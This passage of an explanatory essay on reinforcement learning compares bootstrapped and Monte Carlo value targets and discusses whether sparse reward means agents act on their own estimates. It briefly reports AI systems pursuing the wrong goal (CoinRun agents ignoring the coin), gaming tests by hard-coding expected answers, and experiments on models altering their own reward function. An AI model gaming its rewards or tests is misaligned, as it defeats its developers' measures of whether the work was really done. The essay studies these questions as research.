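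Bootstrapping did much better than Monte Carlo on the two measures that follow estimates through an attempt. But these measures give higher scores to estimates that rise and fall steadily, and accurate estimates may not do so, because a robot's chance of success may stay flat for a long time and then jump. Monte Carlo did better on the only direct test of accuracy, which used the last estimate in each attempt. Neither result shows which version gives more accurate probabilities halfway through an attempt. Testing that would require repeated attempts from the same intermediate states.

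The results seem to conflict with the 2018 finding that Monte Carlo targets are better for learning from images. This may be because eVTA₀ started from a large pretrained model that could already interpret images, so it relied less on the targets to learn that skill. The Monte Carlo targets also differed. The 2018 learner predicted rewards within 32 steps, while the robot model had to predict the same final outcome from every image in an attempt.

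Wu and colleagues then used the estimates to train robot policies, setting the reward at each step to the estimated chance of success minus 1. After 6,400 training episodes, success rates on the four groups of tasks were 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points above those of the initial policy. The policy's learning algorithm treats these estimates as rewards, so they would appear as observed reward in a log of its targets, even though they are another model's bootstrapped estimates. If the programmer keeps updating that model during training, as Wu and colleagues did with real robots, the reward function also changes.

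### Language models, with and without a critic

Training a language model without value estimates is practical when it gets a single score for each finished answer, because it can answer the same question many times. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a question and subtracts the group's average score from each score. If three of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.375. Before any rescaling, the training signal is 0.625 for every token of a correct answer and −0.375 for every token of a wrong one. This signal comes entirely from observed reward, so b is zero.

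GRPO gets no signal from a group if all eight answers are right or all are wrong, because every difference is zero. It also gives every token in an answer the same number, so the signal doesn't distinguish the parts that made the answer succeed from the rest. A critic can supply that information by estimating the chance of success partway through, but it adds a second network to train and introduces that network's errors.

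PPO with γ = λ = 1 uses a critic but doesn't bootstrap. The policy's signal is the final score minus the critic's estimate for the current state. An inaccurate critic makes this signal noisier but doesn't change its average effect on the policy, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action being judged. The mixed settings described earlier, with a lower λ for the policy than for the critic, make the policy's signal less noisy but add some bias.

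Wu and colleagues tested both GRPO and PPO on robots, but did not compare the two. On their longest tasks, GRPO with groups of eight attempts and only a success-or-failure reward lowered the success rate by 1.4 points, while GRPO with rewards from eVTA₀ raised it by 10.8 points. In a shorter test on easier tasks, PPO with λ = 0.95 also got worse when the only reward was the outcome, and improved with the learned rewards. They list a single random seed for both experiments. The results suggest that removing the critic doesn't solve sparse reward within a small training budget, but robots can make far fewer attempts than language models can.

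### A procedure for choosing

1. Check where the data come from. If the agent learns from its own recent episodes, long targets are safe to try. If it learns from recordings by other policies, start with one-step targets and extend them only with a gate or a correction for the recorded actions.
2. Find the shortest target that could work. It should cover any fixed delay between an action and its reward. If a hidden variable affects the outcome, the average return should span several times the period over which that variable's effect lasts.
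3. If the only reward is a final score and repeated attempts at the same task are cheap, try a method with no bootstrapping before adding a critic.
4. Otherwise, train with a few settings that differ clearly in b, such as targets of 1, 5 and 20 steps at γ = 0.99. Values of λ between 0.8 and 0.9 would differ much less.
5. Compare each critic's estimates with fresh Monte Carlo returns, and compare the policies by the reward they collect. If the estimates are badly wrong far from the reward, use longer targets. If they are roughly right on average but fluctuate from one update to the next, use shorter ones.
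6. Repeat the comparison later in training, since the best length tends to fall as the estimates improve.

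## Judging what a high share says about an agent's motivation

In a long task with one reward at the end, value estimates can supply over 99% of most targets. It is tempting to conclude that the agent's own estimates, rather than reward, are what move it. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reward is rare.
2. Between rewards, the learner trains on its own value estimates.
3. The agent chooses its actions by consulting those estimates.
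4. Therefore the agent acts on its estimates and not on reward.

The same reasoning applies to animals if innate rewards such as food and warmth replace the programmer's reward function. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a model of the brain that fits these premises well, though his own caveats weaken the argument. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* announces the latest revision of his essays on the subject.

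### Overriding and deferring

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by the genes. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, learns during the animal's life. It contains a predictor that learns to predict a certain signal a fraction of a second ahead, say 0.3 seconds.

For motivation, that signal is valence, a single number for how good or bad the present thought or plan is. The Steering Subsystem sets it in one of two modes. In override mode, it uses its own information, such as pain, taste or warmth, and the predictor learns to match the result. In defer mode, it copies the predictor's current prediction, so the predictor's later output becomes the training target for its earlier one. Valence also controls behaviour. A thought persists and can move the muscles if its valence is positive,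 but is replaced by another thought if its valence is negative.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who feels cold downstairs, thinks of a cosy sweater and walks upstairs to get it. The walk takes about 30 seconds, during which nothing happens that the brainstem could register as good. The person keeps walking because the predictor's prediction is positive and the Steering Subsystem copies it. Putting on the sweater then triggers an override, because the brainstem can detect warmth and touch. At 0.3 seconds per prediction, the walk contains about 100 targets, and all but the last are the predictor's own output.

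Textbook TD learning adds reward and estimate together to form a target, whereas Byrnes's circuit uses one or the other. Its predictor therefore learns to expect the next override instead of the sum of all future rewards. The two versions behave alike for a program like AlphaGo, which gets a single reward at the end of each game. Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to his version, partly because 40 seconds of pain from a stubbed toe doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as 20 seconds. He also expects brains to blend the two modes in varying proportions.

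### When deferring teaches nothing

If a predictor's input stays the same, it learns nothing by deferring to its own estimate, because the target equals the output and the error is zero whatever the guess is. The corridor learner whose estimates all started at 5 also had zero error until the correction from the final reward arrived.

Byrnes illustrates this with a story by the psychiatrist David Burns, who as a schoolboy cured his fear of heights by standing on top of a tall ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished for good. On Byrnes's reading, the fear predictors learned nothing during those 15 minutes because their input stayed the same and their whole training target was their own output. He attributes the cure to the brainstem, which forced the body to calm down and so created the error that retrained the predictors.

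A learner that defers to its own value estimate still learns when its input changes. Suppose the person on the stairs remembers that the sweater is in the wash. The value estimate drops, and the new estimate becomes the training target for the earlier one, without any override. This is ordinary TD learning. Byrnes adds that the brain should skip some of these updates. If a phone alarm interrupts someone's homework, the change in valence is not evidence about whether the last step of algebra was a good idea, so he proposes that the learning rate briefly falls to zero.

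Value can move back many steps in a single update. If it moved back only one step per repetition, at 0.3 seconds a step, a holiday planned a month ahead would need millions of repetitions, and people manage without them. Byrnes's explanation is that some concepts stay active throughout a plan. When someone goes upstairs for a sweater, the thought of getting it is present from the foot of the stairs until the sweater goes on. The predictor applies the same function to the same input at the start and the end, so one update at the end raises the estimate for the whole walk. If the walk has 100 steps, a table with a separate entry for each would need 100 trips under one-step learning. Counting bootstrapped targets can therefore greatly overstate how much of the learning passed through them.

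Overrides aren't pure observation either. A person lying alone in bed can think of something funny and laugh, and the laughter triggers a positive override although nothing outside has happened. Byrnes also describes an animal that has learned to expect bad things from a salty taste and then becomes short of salt. A second learned predictor signals that salt is coming, and the Steering Subsystem uses this to override the negative guess. Counting every override as observed reward would therefore include some learned predictions. The same would be true of a log of the robot policies trained on eVTA₀'s estimates.

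The model is a hypothesis. Byrnes says he has no conclusive proof of it, and that he worked through the behaviour of the simplified circuit in his head without simulating it.

### Testing the premises

Whether reward is rare depends partly on what counts as reward. One can describe a mid-game move in Go as earning a reward of zero or as earning no reward, and the program learns the same thing either way. The absence of an expected reward can also correct an estimate. In a version of Byrnes's circuit that controls digestive enzymes, producing enzymes for a long time without food arriving triggers an override, just as a final reward of zero lowers an estimate in the random walk.

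The premise about training between rewards is true for one-step targets, and for most of a long episode at λ = 0.95. It is false for Monte Carlo targets. Even where it is true, the learner may learn nothing from a target made of estimates, as in the ladder example.

Whether an agent uses its value estimates to choose actions depends on its design. A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. A chess or Go program that searches a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions with a value network also relies on its estimates. In PPO, the policy alone picks the actions, so a programmer could delete the critic after training without changing what the agent does, and GRPO trains a model without a critic.

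Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic also misjudged the new levels, as its estimates rose near the end of the level and the presence of a visible coin had no detectable effect on them.

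The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. The actual agent kept running right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, because its policy had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. This is one game, and the policy and critic disagreed in levels unlike those used in training. But it shows that a critic's estimates don't always reveal what an actor–critic agent will do.

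CoinRun also shows that what an agent pursues can change while its reward stays equally sparse. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it in new places. The only reward was still for reaching the coin, so the mix of reward and value estimates in the training targets can hardly have changed. Varied levels don't always prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents in grid worlds still learned it under standard training on randomised levels, but less often when training favoured levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable reward.

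The conclusion about acting on estimates therefore holds for some designs, but not because reward is sparse. Reward arrives after an action, so an agent has to choose using something it has already learned, even if every step is rewarded. The one-step and Monte Carlo learners in the ten-state corridor ended with identical tables, so an agent choosing actions from either table would behave the same way, even though reward made up very different shares of the two learners' targets.

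### Reward's influence and the agent's choices

Reward still matters to an agent that acts on its estimates, because reward can determine what those estimates become. Suppose an agent stands at a fork between two corridors of ten states each. The left corridor gives a reward of 1 at the end, and the right gives 0.5. The agent has learned both values exactly and always takes the corridor with the higher estimate. The learning rate and γ are both 1.

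Now the left corridor stops giving reward. A one-step learner passes the change back one state per episode, so it keeps walking left for ten episodes and turns right in the eleventh. A Monte Carlo learner walks left once more and then turns right. Both learners make each choice from their stored estimates, and the reward determines which choice they settle on. The bootstrapped share here affects how long old estimates keep guiding the agent after the reward has changed.

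Byrnes draws a similar lesson from MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model of its environment. He argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that if MuZero's reward function always returned zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never begin fighting for justice. He holds that all human desires, including compassion, come directly or indirectly from innate reward. This claim is about where desires originate, so a person could still spend most of the day acting on learned values.

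People can also change their values without receiving any reward. In a set of slides, De Font Reaulx gives the example of wanting a donut, reading that it contains 600 calories, and wanting it less. De Font Reaulx treats reward as evidence about what is valuable, and reasoning can supplement that evidence. The one-step learner at the fork needed ten disappointing walks to change its choice, while reading a sentence on a label can have a similar effect on a person at once. Neither the reward in a target nor the bootstrapped estimate accounts for the change that comes from reading the label.

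Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward changes an agent by strengthening the computations that led to it, and that reward is not what a trained agent is trying to get. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move it to the bin. The robot may come to pursue tidiness without caring about the reward signal. It might even avoid pressing the button that delivers reward, because doing so would retrain it to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

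Turner's original argument concerned policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, makes each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it. It needs no value estimates, so b is zero and the whole training signal is observed reward. The trained agent still acts on dispositions stored in its network, and on Turner's account it need not care about reward. If that is right, indifference to reward does not depend on a high bootstrapped share.

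He also qualifies the claim that reward determines the final values. Convergence proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action, but a person may deliberately avoid cocaine and so never learn its value from experience.

An agent that searches for plans with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward, and Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined that way. He has also withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments, which was that a learner can't come to pursue reward early in training because it doesn't yet have the concept of reward. Language models learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins, so that training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

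### Evidence about training and evidence about control

To find out how reward influenced training, the experimenter has to change the reward and train again. If two runs differ only in their reward functions and the agents behave differently, the change in reward caused the difference, however small reward's share of the targets. Withholding reward partway through a run measures only how much the learner can still improve using values it has already stored.

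The experimenter switches learning off and changes one component at a time to find out what controls the agent's current behaviour. The table shows the immediate effect of each change on the agent's choices, assuming that the agent doesn't receive reward as an input and that PPO's policy and critic share no layers.

| Change with learning off | Q-learning | PPO | Language model trained with GRPO |
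|---|---|---|---|
| Set reward to zero | None | None | None |
| Scramble the value estimates | Choices become arbitrary | None | No critic to scramble |
| Scramble the policy network | No separate policy | Choices become arbitrary | Choices become arbitrary |

The top row is the same for all three, even though their bootstrapped weights range from zero to nearly one. If the policy and critic share layers, as they often do, scrambling those layers would disrupt both, so the test would show little. The permeable wall in CoinRun is a better test for such agents because it leaves the network intact and creates a situation where the critic and the policy conflict.

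Testing whether an agent wants reward for its own sake is harder. Turner proposes offering it a choice between reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward. An agent that reliably takes the reward across many kinds of task counts as a reward optimiser. Finding a loophole in the task isn't enough to show this, since an agent that writes the expected answers into a program may only be trying to pass the program's tests. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never altered its own reward function, even after training that nudged it towards doing so. A model's writing about wanting reward is also weak evidence, because the model may be repeating a phrase from its training text or using "reward" to mean doing well.

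### Reading and editing the critic

Seth Herd, who has built computational models of decision-making in the brain, thinks the critic is a convenient place to control an AI system. He suggests that human preferences are largely the output of a critic that works through the dopamine system and can assign value even to abstractions such as freedom. A similar critic in a machine would provide a single readout of how strongly the machine will pursue whatever it is considering. Developers would give the machine a new value, such as human flourishing, by prompting it to think about that concept and then strengthening the connections from the active concepts to the critic.

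Herd doesn't claim this would solve the whole problem, since developers would still have to find the right concepts, decide what they want the system to value, and keep its values from shifting later. But he thinks a strong critic makes a system more capable, which would give developers a reason to include one.

The CoinRun result counts against using the critic this way in a PPO-like agent, and a similar objection exists for people. Heroin would strongly excite most people's reward circuitry, yet most people don't seek it out. The objection is that the critic's past training of the actor has stored this aversion in the actor, so reading only the critic would give a wrong picture of the person's preferences. Herd replies that the critic also assigns a very negative value to the life of an addict, and that it evaluates the outcomes people imagine when they plan. His proposal is therefore more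 plausible for agents that evaluate plans with a critic before acting than for agents that act directly from a policy.

An edit may also fail to last, because an edited estimate is just a new initial guess for a TD learner. Its influence fades with further training unless the rewards support the new value. A lasting change would require changing the reward function too, and Byrnes prioritizes designing that function. He also doubts that reading a brain-like system's learned concepts would be enough to make it safe. Some concepts may be impossible to describe, there could be millions of them, and they would keep changing as the system learned. A company that kept pausing its system to inspect it could also lose out to a less careful competitor.

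A critic is also hard to interpret because its value estimates don't distinguish ends from means. A state can have a high value because it yields reward itself or because it leads to other states that do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which mixing even a little of this instrumental value into a reward function leads to very poor results, as measured by the true reward.

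Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 each time it completes a loop of 100 steps, with γ = 0.99. The state just before the reward has a value of 1.58. A designer takes the correct values from a critic and, on every step, adds 5% of the current state's value to the reward. If the agent can wait in place, staying forever in the state before the reward now yields a discounted total of 7.9, while continuing round the loop yields 6.2. The best policy is to stop one step short of the goal and never collect the original reward. This happens with any addition above about 2.4%. Potential-based shaping prevents this because it rewards changes in value, so the agent gets nothing extra for standing still next to the goal.

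Researchers have begun to look for value estimates inside language models. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model's answer would be correct. They used TD learning with a single reward at the end of each answer, so nearly all of the probe's own targets were bootstrapped. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer to make its predictions.

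The researchers then set the most important 1% of these neurons to zero, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. In a test on one layer, the model's recall of facts changed by less than four percentage points. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those that simply have large activations.

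The researchers added the probe as a critic, and the model doesn't use it when generating text. Silencing the neurons damaged the model's reasoning, which shows that the reasoning depends on them but not that they encode the model's preferences. To test Herd's proposal, researchers would raise the value of one outcome and check whether the model starts pursuing it while its other abilities stay intact.
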